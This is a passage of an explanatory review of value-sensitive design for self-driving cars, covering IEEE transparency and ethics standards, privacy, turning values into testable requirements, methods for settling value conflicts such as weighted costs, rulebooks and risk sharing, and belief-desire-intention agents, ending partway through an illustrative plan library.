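Level 4 for investigators goes well beyond ordinary practice. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what had gone wrong but not why. IEEE Spectrum reports that a newer IEEE standard covers "black boxes" for self-driving cars, updating 2004 rules for car recorders. A recorder can only store reasons that the software produces, so Level 4 also restricts how engineers can build the decision layer.

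A company's statement that its car "complies with IEEE 7001" would mean little, because under the draft a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A decent user manual would be enough for a robotaxi to comply. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare statement misleading and want a separate result for each group, with an ethical risk assessment to guide how high each level should be. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the fictional maker stops at level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, which a robotaxi company would find hard to claim about its cars.

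### Transparency as a means, and its tension with privacy

More transparency is not always better, although these scales could suggest that it is. Umbrello and Yampolskiy, who use transparency as their example for the values hierarchy, argue against making it a goal in itself. They call it an instrumental value, one that matters because it supports others such as safety and trust. If a law required companies to publish all their source code, for instance, attackers could manipulate the code and companies would have less reason to innovate. Winfield and colleagues add that explanations can make people over-confident in a system.

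*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, also leaves transparency out of its core principles. It separates "machine transparency", which covers the system's workings and outputs, from "assurance transparency", which covers the human decisions behind it. The car's log can show that the planner applied a cap of 7.8 m/s, but only the team's records can show who chose a braking rate of 5 m/s² and why.

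The tension is easiest to see with privacy. A log detailed enough for an investigator may contain video of everybody who used the crossing that day and a history of the passenger's trips. Umbrello and Yampolskiy point out that the same people often want both to see how a system works and to keep their own data private, and that either can increase their trust in the system.

The requirements for the car's recorder depend on what the team means by privacy. Van de Poel applies three conceptions of privacy to a health app, and they can also be applied to the recorder. If privacy means secrecy, the recorder should store as little as possible, perhaps only the positions of people near the car, and delete the rest after an uneventful trip. If it means control over one's information, people should decide who receives theirs. A passenger can do that in an app, but a pedestrian behind a van has no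 practical way to give or refuse consent. Under the third, contextual integrity, information should flow only where the setting makes it appropriate, so the company could give the video to a crash investigator but not to an advertiser. This conception probably fits the street best, though someone still has to list the permitted recipients.

### IEEE 7000, a standard process

In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) complain that VSD gives companies no strict process to follow, a criticism similar to the one behind the Stanford workshop. They propose using IEEE 7000 instead, a standard whose working group Spiekermann helped lead as vice-chair. The standard took five years to write, and according to the magazine Technology and Society, the group answered more than a thousand comments before IEEE approved the text in June 2021. The international standards bodies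 ISO and IEC adopted it the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the adopted text, lists five processes:

1. **Concept of operations and context exploration.** The team describes what the system will do, where, and whom it will affect.
2. **Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation.** Stakeholders consider the system's benefits and harms if it came into wide use, its long-term effect on people's character, and the principles that team members would want to preserve. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the resulting groups of values.
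3. **Ethical requirements definition.** The team writes an "ethical value requirement" for each aspect of each value, if possible with a threshold that a test can use.
4. **Ethical risk-based design.** The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement, and designs a "control" against each threat.
5. **Transparency management.** The team keeps and shares information about the other four processes.

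Process 4 adds a step that the values hierarchy lacks, which is to identify threats to a requirement and controls against them. At the crossing, the car could fail to stop within the sight distance because rain reduces the braking rate, dirt on a sensor shortens the sight distance, or the map omits the crossing. The controls might be a lower speed cap on wet roads, an automatic check of the lenses, and a rule that the car looks for crossings itself instead of relying on the map. For systems that put health at risk, the team also estimates each threat's likelihood and potential damage, and documents any remaining risk.

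Some requirements are met through staffing or agreements rather than software. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, a shop whose app lets customers request help has to employ enough staff to answer. A robotaxi company might likewise need a depot crew to clean the sensors, or an agreement with the city about parking near crossings.

A "Value Register" links each value, requirement, threat and control by number, so the company can later show why it built a feature. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work, but everyone else remains responsible for ethics too.

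The evidence for the process comes largely from its developers. In a case study with a telemedicine start-up, students found 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits, and Spiekermann and Winkler report detecting ten times as many harms as in ordinary development. However, finding more harms does not show that the product improved. Spiekermann and Winkler also acknowledge that managers resist changes once a product's business purpose is fixed, and that suppliers must be willing to open up their systems. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) lists earlier applications of the method to smart toys, food delivery, telemedicine and conversational agents, none of which is a self-driving vehicle. The standard is also voluntary, as *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) notes, so a company can drop the process if it dislikes the findings.

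### A family vehicle

*Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) describes a German project that applied VSD to autoELF, a driverless car meant to carry children and elderly relatives on their own. The researchers studied the jobs a parent does besides driving, such as supervising children and making sure everybody gets out safely.

The engineers had already written early requirements from the passengers' point of view. When they looked for other stakeholders, their list grew to ten groups, including developers, maintenance staff and the control-room operators who would help a stranded car. They then noted which values each planned function served and which it impaired. Letting people out only at suitable places serves safety and accessibility but reduces freedom. It could raise or lower trust, because passengers may feel protected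 or may feel trapped in a car that won't stop. Preventing children from changing the destination mostly serves the parents' values at the expense of the children's. This analysis also revealed a conflict between developers and operators, who want extensive transparency, and users, who want privacy.

The clearest example of this translation concerns health monitoring, which would let the car respond to a medical emergency. Because of privacy concerns, the example decision is that the car will not store health data. The requirement becomes "the system shall delete health data of passengers after their ride is completed". This is much easier to test, but its meaning is slightly different. The car may now store the data during the ride, and without a deadline "after" could mean a second or a month. Neither change is necessarily wrong, since the monitor needs some data to work with, but each is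 a judgement that should be recorded.

The case study shows that car engineers can fit VSD into their usual development process, and that it reveals stakeholders and conflicts they had missed. The study gives no evidence about the finished vehicle. The design team chose the values itself, without psychologists, and had planned but not yet held interviews with stakeholders. The team also judged that other road users hardly mattered for functions unrelated to driving, so the study did not test the method for people like the pedestrian behind the van.

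### How translation fails

A requirement can be testable and still fail to protect the value it was written for. For example, a farmer could meet a requirement of 450 cm² of floor area per hen with a battery cage. When somebody at van de Poel's lecture asked whether concern for welfare should rule out designing such cages, he agreed that the question mattered but said his approach did not cover it. Similarly, a robotaxi company might count collisions at half-hidden crossings and see the number fall because nervous pedestrians had stopped using them. The team can notice this kind of failure when the measurement improves but complaints continue, so it has to keep asking people on the street after the car has passed its tests.

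Other values go unmeasured. The stopping-distance equation doesn't account for fright, so a car that obeys the cap may still frighten a pedestrian by braking hard and stopping right at their feet. A written hierarchy would list calmness with nothing beneath it, which would at least make the omission visible. The team could then require a minimum distance between the stopped car and the pedestrian as a rough substitute, or have pedestrians judge the manoeuvre in a trial. Graubohm and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with trust. They adopted a careful definition of it but still could not say whether several of their functions would increase or reduce it.

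Finally, people can forget why a requirement exists. Years later, an engineer may find an unexplained limit of 7.8 m/s in the code. She may leave it alone for fear of breaking something, even if worn brakes or a lower sensor position mean it should now be stricter. Or she may delete it because it slows the car down. The numbered links in a Value Register are meant to prevent this. A team can test the links by picking a few limits from the code and asking a colleague who did not write them what each one is for.

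Software can help with some of this checking. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) records values as goals alongside a system's ordinary functions and turns them into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. A program then checks whether the rules are well formed and whether any conflict. The paper demonstrates the approach on a network of medical body sensors. For the car, such a program might detect a conflict between a rule capping speed near parked vans and a rule against holding up traffic, but it could not detect that a rule about fright was missing.

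## Deciding what the car does when values conflict

A team that has turned every value into a requirement may find that no speed at the half-hidden crossing meets them all. The philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel use the term "moral overload" for having more obligations than one design can meet. In their view, the unmet obligation still holds and is a reason to change the technology or its surroundings so that the conflict arises less often, for example by fitting a sensor with a better view past the van. Until somebody does that, the decision layer needs a way to settle the conflict every time the car drives down the street.

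Engineers can give each harm a numerical weight and add up the weights, or rank the rules so that the more important one takes precedence. They can also calculate how much risk each person bears and share it out, or limit which conflicts the car may settle by itself. The choice affects the car's speed, what a tester can check, and what accurate explanations the car can give for its decisions.

### Weighted costs

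In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) assigned numerical values to the outcomes at a crossing much like the one in the running example. The simulated road, modelled on one at Stanford University, has two lanes and a large vehicle parked just before the crossing.

The speed controller is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The program stores a probability that somebody is crossing and updates it from two observations. One is whether the pedestrian detector has found anyone. The other is how much of the road ahead is out of the laser scanner's view, which the program measures by dividing the road into tiles a third of a metre wide and counting the hidden ones. It then sets the car's speed to a percentage of the desired speed,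 in steps of 10. An algorithm works out the best choices in advance, using these rewards and penalties:

- +100 for reaching the end of the path
- −50 for not yielding to a pedestrian
- −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s while the view is blocked

The 6 m/s figure is a little below the 7.8 m/s stopping-distance cap. Thornton's planner may exceed 6 m/s whenever the gain is worth more than 5, whereas a car that exceeds the cap fails its test.

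Thornton compared this controller with a simpler one that slows the car in proportion to the number of hidden tiles. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the simpler controller slowed the car, sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP controller, which Thornton judged too conservative, slowed the car to about 2 m/s and could not get it round the parked vehicle.

The weights were only part of the cause. The steering program looked ahead over a distance that shrank as the car slowed, so at 2 m/s it could not plan a path long enough to go round the obstacle. Saying that the car had put safety before mobility would have been plausible, but it would have left out this planning limit.

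The algorithm also assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. Thornton considered this acceptable, reasoning that the car's actions do not gather information. But edging past a van does gather information, since every metre reveals more of the kerb, and human drivers do it partly to see more.

Weighted costs are fairly easy to check. Engineers can inspect the speeds the controller will choose before it drives a real car, and an investigator with a good log can recalculate the total. But these checks only show that the planner followed its weights. A pedestrian who asks why the car did not slow down learns little from being told that the alternative scored worse, and may reasonably ask why failing to yield has a cost of 50 and not 500. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argues that design choices in the mathematics of these vehicles matter far more morally than the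 trolley problem does.

### Revising the controller with value-sensitive design

*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) applies a modified VSD process to the hidden crossing. Its controller chose the car's acceleration directly and ran in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), presents two VSD iterations of the controller. It also links moral theories to programming choices by likening a duty that must not be broken to a constraint, and a theory that judges actions by their results to a cost.

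Yusha'u (2022), in *Agent-Based Ethical Decision-Making Control Optimization Framework for Self-driving Vehicles*, a thesis at the University of Salford, works through two iterations of the same design problem and documents the changes in detail:

| Feature | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A van hides part of the crossing | No van; a pedestrian is at the roadside |
| Information about the pedestrian | Crossing or not | Position, and whether distracted, walking or stopped |
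| Law and safety | One combined requirement | Two requirements with separate weights |
| Hardest braking | 3 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Smoothness | Penalty for changes in speed | Penalty for changes in acceleration |

The new braking limit is the clearest improvement. The old one was meant for passengers' comfort, and a review of the first iteration showed that it put comfort ahead of safety. A car travelling at 11.2 m/s needs about 21 m to stop when braking at 3 m/s², compared with about 6 m at 10 m/s², not counting the distance it travels during its reaction time.

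The second iteration also shows how a weight's label can mislead. Yusha'u gave a walking pedestrian an 86.7% probability of entering the crossing, based on observations of real pedestrians. At that probability, the penalties for safety and legality together stopped the car from approaching, so Yusha'u set the legality weight to zero for walking pedestrians. The simulated car still stopped for the pedestrian, but anyone reading the weights would conclude that it disregards the law when a pedestrian is most likely to step out.

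Yusha'u took the values from research literature rather than from stakeholders, and chose the weights by trial. The thesis proposes a Pareto analysis to let other people influence the choice. Engineers run many simulations with different weights and keep the designs in which no objective can be improved without making another worse. They measure the car's speed at the crossing, the average time the manoeuvre takes and the sharpest change in acceleration. Policymakers and public-interest groups could then choose among the remaining designs. Weights are hard to interpret, and this is probably the best remedy, since people can judge an extra two seconds of delay much more easily than a coefficient of 0.25.

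### Ranked rules

A team can also rank safety above delay, so that it doesn't have to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for this at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

Each rule in a rulebook gives an outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. The score must distinguish small violations from large ones, because a car may have to break a rule for a good reason. If any speeding scored 1, slowing down again would not improve the score of a car that had already broken the limit. Counting the seconds above the limit avoids this. For collisions with people, the suggested score is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The method never excludes an outcome as unacceptable, since the car must still choose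 when every option is bad.

The rules have a partial order, which means that the team ranks some pairs of rules and may leave others unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less:

*x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)*

An example from the paper applies to the parked van. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Suppose the team ranks getting past the obstacle highest and a short path lowest, but does not rank "leave enough room" against "stay in lane". Both ways of passing then beat stopping, but the rulebook does not determine which is better. If the team ranks "leave enough room" higher, the car crosses the boundary, and if it ranks "stay in lane" higher, the car squeezes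 past. Censi and colleagues obtained both paths from the planner of their research car, a Renault Zoe, by reversing the ranking of these two rules.

Because a rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked, a public authority could fix the most important rankings and let each company complete the rest. Censi and colleagues prove that a company can rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into a suitable combined score, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference between outcomes in the original rulebook. An inspector could therefore check the company's changes without simulating every street. Censi and colleagues also argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering every rule in Massachusetts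 or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

A ranking can still contain a questionable value judgement. In one experiment, the researchers made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The car, travelling at 9.5 m/s, could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the researchers ranked avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and accepted a faster impact with a vehicle driving on the wrong side. This ranking protects people who keep to their own lane, but it also protects the company from liability. Whoever writes a public rulebook would have to decide whether fault should matter more than the severity of the crash.

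Priorities may also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance that may drive against traffic. It includes an algorithm that starts with a default ranking of rules and swaps groups of them until the ranking best matches people's preferences between recorded trajectories. This could save engineers a lot of debate, but the ranking would depend on whom they asked. Passengers, for example, might rank a close pass differently from pedestrians.

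### The same crossing under both methods

This illustrative calculation, which is not a result from any of these studies, uses the penalties of 50 and 5 from Thornton's controller and an invented penalty of 8 for the delay caused by slowing. If *p* is the probability that a pedestrian steps out and the car fails to yield, the penalty for keeping speed is 50*p* + 5. Slowing is assumed to remove that danger. The ranked rule puts yielding to pedestrians above avoiding delay.

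| Probability *p* | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of slowing | Weighted costs | Ranked rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 8 | Slow | Slow |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 8 | Keep speed | Slow |

With these weights, the car keeps its speed whenever *p* is below 0.06. The argument for keeping speed when *p* is 0.01 is that slowing achieves nothing 99 times out of 100 but delays the passenger and the driver behind every time. Cities also accept some risk to save travel time when they set a speed limit of 25 mph instead of 10.

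The case for slowing is that the pedestrian would bear nearly all the harm and gain nothing from the passenger's earlier arrival. A probability of 0.01 is also high for an event that could injure someone. If slowing takes about a second and a half, then over 100 passes it delays the passengers by two and a half minutes in total and spares one pedestrian a likely impact at about 9 m/s. So slowing looks right, and the penalty of 50 seems too low. With a penalty of 500, keeping speed would have a cost of 10, and the weighted planner would slow down too.

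The ranked rule becomes hard to defend when the probability that somebody is there is tiny. At one in a million, the car would still slow every time, and passengers would lose about 17 days in total for each encounter avoided. The stopping-distance cap also slows the car however small the probability is, because its formula doesn't include that probability.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adapts rulebooks to decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. The original rulebooks paper, which Wongpiromsarn co-wrote, compares outcomes that have already happened. A planner does not know the outcome yet, so the newer version gives each rule a measure of risk, *ρ*, and a threshold, *γ*. The violation score is *max(ρ − γ, 0)*, so all manoeuvres below the threshold count as equally acceptable under that rule, and a lower-ranked rule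 such as avoiding delay can decide between them.

The choice of risk measure can reverse the decision. This table applies four measures that the paper allows to a harm of 50 and, for illustration, a threshold of 1:

| Risk measure | Risk at *p* = 0.01 | Risk at *p* = 0.2 | Decision at *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.5 | 10 | Keep speed |
| Worst possible harm | 50 | 50 | Slow |
| Harm not exceeded in 90% of cases (value at risk) | 0 | 50 | Keep speed |
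| Average harm in the worst 10% of cases (conditional value at risk) | 5 | 50 | Slow |

Value at risk is a poor choice here because, at the 90% level, it ignores any harm with a probability below 10%, however severe. The other three measures are defensible, so a team needs to record its choice of measure and threshold as value judgements, along with the ranking.

Wongpiromsarn also allows for people reacting to the car. For example, a pedestrian may be more likely to cross if the car slows than if it speeds up. This is realistic, but a planner could then calculate that driving faster reduces the risk of a collision because pedestrians will be too frightened to cross. To prevent that, the rulebook would need a separate rule against intimidating people.

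Ranked rules are better for explanations than a single total. Wongpiromsarn proves that any manoeuvre that does better than the optimal manoeuvre on one rule must do worse on another rule that is not lower in rank. The car could therefore report that keeping its speed would have saved 1.5 seconds but exceeded the permitted risk to pedestrians. A tester can check both claims against the log.

Rulebooks can also contain weighted costs. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), which extends the method to optimal control, notes that the team can combine the rules into a weighted sum if they all have equal rank. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) brings rulebook priorities into a controller for real-time driving.

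### Sharing risk among road users

In the calculation above, a harm of 50 counts the same whoever suffers it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that calculates a separate risk for each road user. It works in four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk of each path to every road user.
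2. It sorts the paths into levels of validity, partly by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level, combining risk, comfort and progress.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then plans again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical model based on American crash records estimates the harm from inputs that include speed, mass and the angle of impact. The researchers deliberately left out personal characteristics such as age and gender. Mass explains much of the inequality between road users. By the planner's formula, a 2,000 kg car that hits a standing 80 kg pedestrian changes the pedestrian's speed by 96% of the car's speed, and its own by 4%.

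The planner then combines four principles for distributing risk. The Bayes principle minimises the average risk, and the equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks. The maximin principle minimises the greatest possible harm, even if it is unlikely. The responsibility principle gives less weight to risks borne by the people who created them. With *w* for the weights, the cost is:

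*J(risk) = w(B)·J(Bayes) + w(E)·J(equality) + w(M)·J(maximin) − w(B)·J(responsibility)*

An invented example shows what the equality principle adds and why its weight matters. It gives the first two principles equal weight and leaves out the others:

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Following driver's risk | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
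| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Average risk alone would favour A, which puts all the risk on the pedestrian. Adding equality makes B the best choice, although its total risk is slightly higher. But A and C then score the same, even though C endangers two more people without making the pedestrian any safer. If a team gave equality even more weight, C would score better than A.

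The responsibility principle raises another difficulty. The planner checks whether each road user could have reached the point of collision without breaking a traffic rule. It would give full weight to the safety of a pedestrian with the right of way on a crossing, but less to that of someone who ran into the road illegally. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They never let the reduction reach 100%, because the planner would then ignore that person's safety. They leave the size of the reduction for each kind of violation to future research. A reduction would be especially hard to justify for a child.

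The maximum acceptable risk is the easiest part to check and discuss in public. In the researchers' example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind. If no path meets the limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk. The limit cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues think society should decide the level, as it already does indirectly through speed limits and rules on safe distances.

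They analysed the principles in 2,000 scenarios and published the code. They report that planning only in the passengers' interest leaves vulnerable road users at higher risk. However, the planner adds up risks only for road users it has detected. At the half-hidden crossing, the person behind the van would have no risk value and so would not affect the plan under any of the four principles. To account for such people, engineers would have to add a hypothetical pedestrian behind every parked van and decide how likely that pedestrian is to step out.

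Later work examines whose information the risk calculation should use. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that recent planners calculate risk only from the car's perspective, and that reducing this risk may increase the risk from other road users' perspectives. Its planner can switch between perspectives, and it drives conservatively when other people would find the car's planned actions hard to predict, such as when a pedestrian cannot tell whether the car will stop. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reviews earlier research that takes a different approach, ranking road users and reducing their collision risks in that order. Ranking is simpler to explain than four weighted principles, but it openly gives some people's safety priority over others'.

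An investigator could learn much more from a log of each person's risk than from a single score. The log could show, for example, that braking moved some risk from the pedestrian to the driver behind. The figures are only as reliable as the neural network that predicts people's movements and the model that estimates harm, so a tester would need to check both against real data.

### Limits on what the car may decide alone

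A car may also face conflicts that its designers do not want it to settle. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a dog that runs into the road while another car approaches. The driver can hit the dog, move into the other lane and hope the oncoming car makes room, or leave the road and risk hitting trees. No option is clearly best unless somebody has already ranked the animal, the people and the property.

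Rakow and colleagues propose value-aligned operational design domains, which can keep such decisions away from the car. An ordinary operational design domain (ODD) covers conditions such as roads and weather. The value-aligned version also lists the goals that the car may sacrifice and ranks them by importance, though the ranking can be partial, as in a rulebook. It also sets conditions for entering the domain, conditions that must hold throughout, and exit conditions that specify who takes over.

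In the motorway example, the car may choose by itself between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. It can enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the delay will exceed 20%, it must ask the driver. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it will have to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

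A robotaxi has no driver to ask, so it would have to hand control to remote staff or switch to another set of priorities. At the crossing, a team might let the car trade the passenger's delay against a smooth ride, but not exceed a fixed risk to pedestrians. If the car had waited 30 seconds and could not pass the van without crossing a solid line, it would ask remote staff. Asking would have helped Thornton's car, which was stuck at low speed and had plenty of time.

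Asking a person what to do would not help when a pedestrian appears 10 m ahead, because nobody could understand the scene and reply in under a second. Rakow and colleagues therefore require the car to estimate the last moment when an answer would still be useful and to prepare a fallback manoeuvre. The design team would still have to choose that manoeuvre in advance, using one of the other methods.

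The formal model of conflict also helps designers remove conflicts before the car has to settle them. Changing the goals, beliefs or possible actions in the model may be enough. At the crossing, a better sensor or a message from another car would correct the belief that nobody is there. A lower maximum speed would rule out the dangerous action. Letting the car arrive later would relax the goal that made it drive fast.

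The model is less clear about what it takes to uphold a value over time. It represents the car's social and moral obligations as a second agent that has its own goals but cannot force the car to do anything. Rakow and colleagues leave open how often the car may disregard these goals before it counts as misaligned. They suggest frequency targets as an approximation, such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance driven. A tester could easily check such a target, and it suits emissions, which add up over many journeys. It is less suitable for protecting pedestrians, because a car that gave way at 95% of crossings could meet its target while failing the same people at the same crossing every day.

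Domain limits help with verification because a tester can put the car just inside and just outside each condition and see whether it hands over. They also give the person taking over a clear explanation of the car's goal, its assessment of the situation, and why it could not continue. The proposal is still only a design, and terms such as "normal traffic" need precise definitions before a car could use them.

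### Using the methods together

A team does not have to choose only one method. The following sketch assigns each conflict at the half-hidden crossing to the method that suits it best:

| Conflict | Method | What the team must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's safety against delay | Ranked rule with a risk threshold | The highest acceptable risk, including to a person the sensors cannot see |
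| Passenger's comfort against a few seconds' delay | Weighted costs | Weights that stakeholders have compared through simulated results |
| Pedestrian's safety against the following driver's | Explicit risk sharing | How much risk the car may move from one to the other |
| Waiting behind the van against crossing a solid line | Limit on the car's authority | How long to wait, and whom to ask |

The belief-desire-intention agent that Umbrello and Yampolskiy recommend could use these priorities to select its plans. The team also has to specify what the car should do when it cannot meet the top rule. If a child runs out 5 m ahead, every available path may exceed the acceptable risk. A planner that rejected all such paths would have none left, so it needs an instruction for that case, such as braking as hard as possible even if the passenger is uncomfortable and the driver behind has little warning.

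## Building the decision-maker as a belief-desire-intention agent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its possible courses of action as written plans, each with a condition for using it. If a car built this way slows at the half-hidden crossing, an engineer can look up which plan was running and which condition allowed it to run. The technique began in 1980s philosophy, and by 1995 a system built on it was being tested on live radar data at Sydney airport.

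### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that an intention is more than a belief combined with a desire. It is part of a plan, usually an incomplete one, and it shapes later reasoning. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting stops considering whether to go, starts working out how to get there, and ignores invitations that clash with it.

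Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for machines. Deliberation takes time, and the world can change before it finishes, so their design uses a "compatibility filter" to discard options that clash with the agent's current plans, without weighing them. An override mechanism lists the conditions that are serious enough to reopen a decision. A car that has committed to passing the crossing slowly need not consider overtaking a cyclist there, but it must reconsider if a pedestrian steps out. The designer has to make the override sensitive enough that the agent reconsiders plans that no longer suit the situation, but not so sensitive that it spends its time deliberating.

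Most later systems follow the definitions in *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995). Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are its objectives, which may conflict, as punctuality and caution do at the crossing. Intentions are the courses of action it has currently chosen. In the Sydney system, one agent worked out the order in which aircraft should land. It kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate. Rao and Georgeff call this single-minded commitment. A "blindly committed" agent would reject any new belief that conflicted with its intentions, which would be disastrous in a car.

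The psychological terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" describe fairly ordinary programming. Rao (1996) observed that working systems have tended to store all three as data structures. For example, the belief that the kerb is clear is stored as an entry in a list.

Faster computers have weakened the original argument for committing to a plan. Zoox's software, for example, can update its predictions ten times a second. But a car that keeps to a plan is easier for the driver behind to anticipate, and a stored intention records what the car was trying to do.

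### One reasoning cycle

A plan in the library has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is the event that brings the plan up for consideration, the guard is the condition on beliefs and goals under which the agent may use it, and the body lists the steps. Rearranged slightly to begin with the sensors, Rao and Georgeff's cycle runs as follows:

1. New information arrives, and the agent adds or removes beliefs. Each change counts as an event.
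2. The agent finds the plans whose triggers match the event.
3. It checks their guards against its current beliefs and goals, and discards the plans that fail.
4. If several plans remain, a selection rule picks one, and the agent adopts it as an intention.
5. The agent carries out the next step of an intention. The step may be an action or a smaller goal, which can trigger further plans.
6. It drops any goals and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible, and starts again.

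To make the cycle fast enough for practical use, Rao and Georgeff allowed only simple, definite beliefs about the present. Their agent can store "pedestrian in view", but not "either a pedestrian or a lamp post" or "a pedestrian, with 30% probability". Somebody therefore has to decide how certain a detection must be before it becomes a belief.

### From sensor readings to beliefs

A program that works with short statements is poorly suited to processing a laser scanner's stream of distances or making the continual small corrections that steering needs. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) therefore divides the work between three components. A "physical engine" of conventional feedback controllers handles speed and steering. An "abstraction agent" turns sensor readings into discrete beliefs, and decisions into instructions for the controllers.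 A "decision-making agent" selects plans. Both agents are written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language.

In Kamali and colleagues' system, vehicles travel in platoons, which are lines of vehicles following a leader driven by a human. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 m and then sends its agreement. A guard on the joining vehicle's lane-change plan lets the agent start the plan only if it believes this agreement has arrived. A human driver carries out the lane change. When the vehicle is less than 20 m from the one ahead, the agent switches on automatic steering, and the gap later closes to about 5 m. The agent decides when each stage may begin but never calculates a steering angle. Kamali and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator and on small outdoor robot vehicles.

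At the half-hidden crossing, the abstraction layer could count the patches of road and kerb hidden from the scanner, as Thornton's speed controller did, and add the belief `kerb_clear` when none remain. It could add `can_stop` when the stopping-distance equation gives less than the distance to the pedestrian. The abstraction layer would then contain two value judgements that an inspector who read only the plans would miss: the decision to plan for braking at 5 m/s² and the confidence needed to report a pedestrian.

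A sound plan can fail if the agent's beliefs are false. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) gives the example of a toy car that has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. It can turn safely if the other car is fast, but not if it is slow. The toy car has a rule that red cars are fast and blue ones slow, but its sensor swaps the two colours at a distance, so it starts with the wrong belief about whether to turn. The sensor reads colours correctly at close range, and the toy car gets that close before it has to decide, so it comes to no harm. At the crossing, the self-driving car would likewise have to drop a false `kerb_clear` belief before it was too close to slow down.

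### A plan library for the half-hidden crossing

This small illustrative library uses the 7.8 m/s speed cap derived earlier. The abstraction layer adds `crossing_ahead` when the car is 40 m from the crossing.

```
PLAN 1: slow down for a hidden kerb
  trigger:  crossing_ahead is added
  guard:    kerb_clear is absent
            pedestrian_in_view is absent
  body:     keep to 7.8 m/s from 10 m before the crossing
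            log "hidden-kerb requirement"
```

PLAN 2: drive past a clear kerb
  trigger:  crossing_ahead is added
  guard:    kerb_clear is present
            pedestrian_in_view is absent
  body:     keep to the limit of 11.2 m/s

PLAN 3: speed up when the view clears
  trigger:  kerb_clear is added
  guard:    crossing_ahead is present
            pedestrian_in_view is absent
  body:     drop Plan 1
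            return gently to 11.2 m/s

PLAN 4: give way
  trigger:  pedestrian_in_view is added
  guard:    crossing_ahead is present
            can_stop is present
  body:     stop before the crossing
            wait until the crossing is empty
            add crossing_ahead again

PLAN 5: emergency
  trigger:  pedestrian_in_view is added
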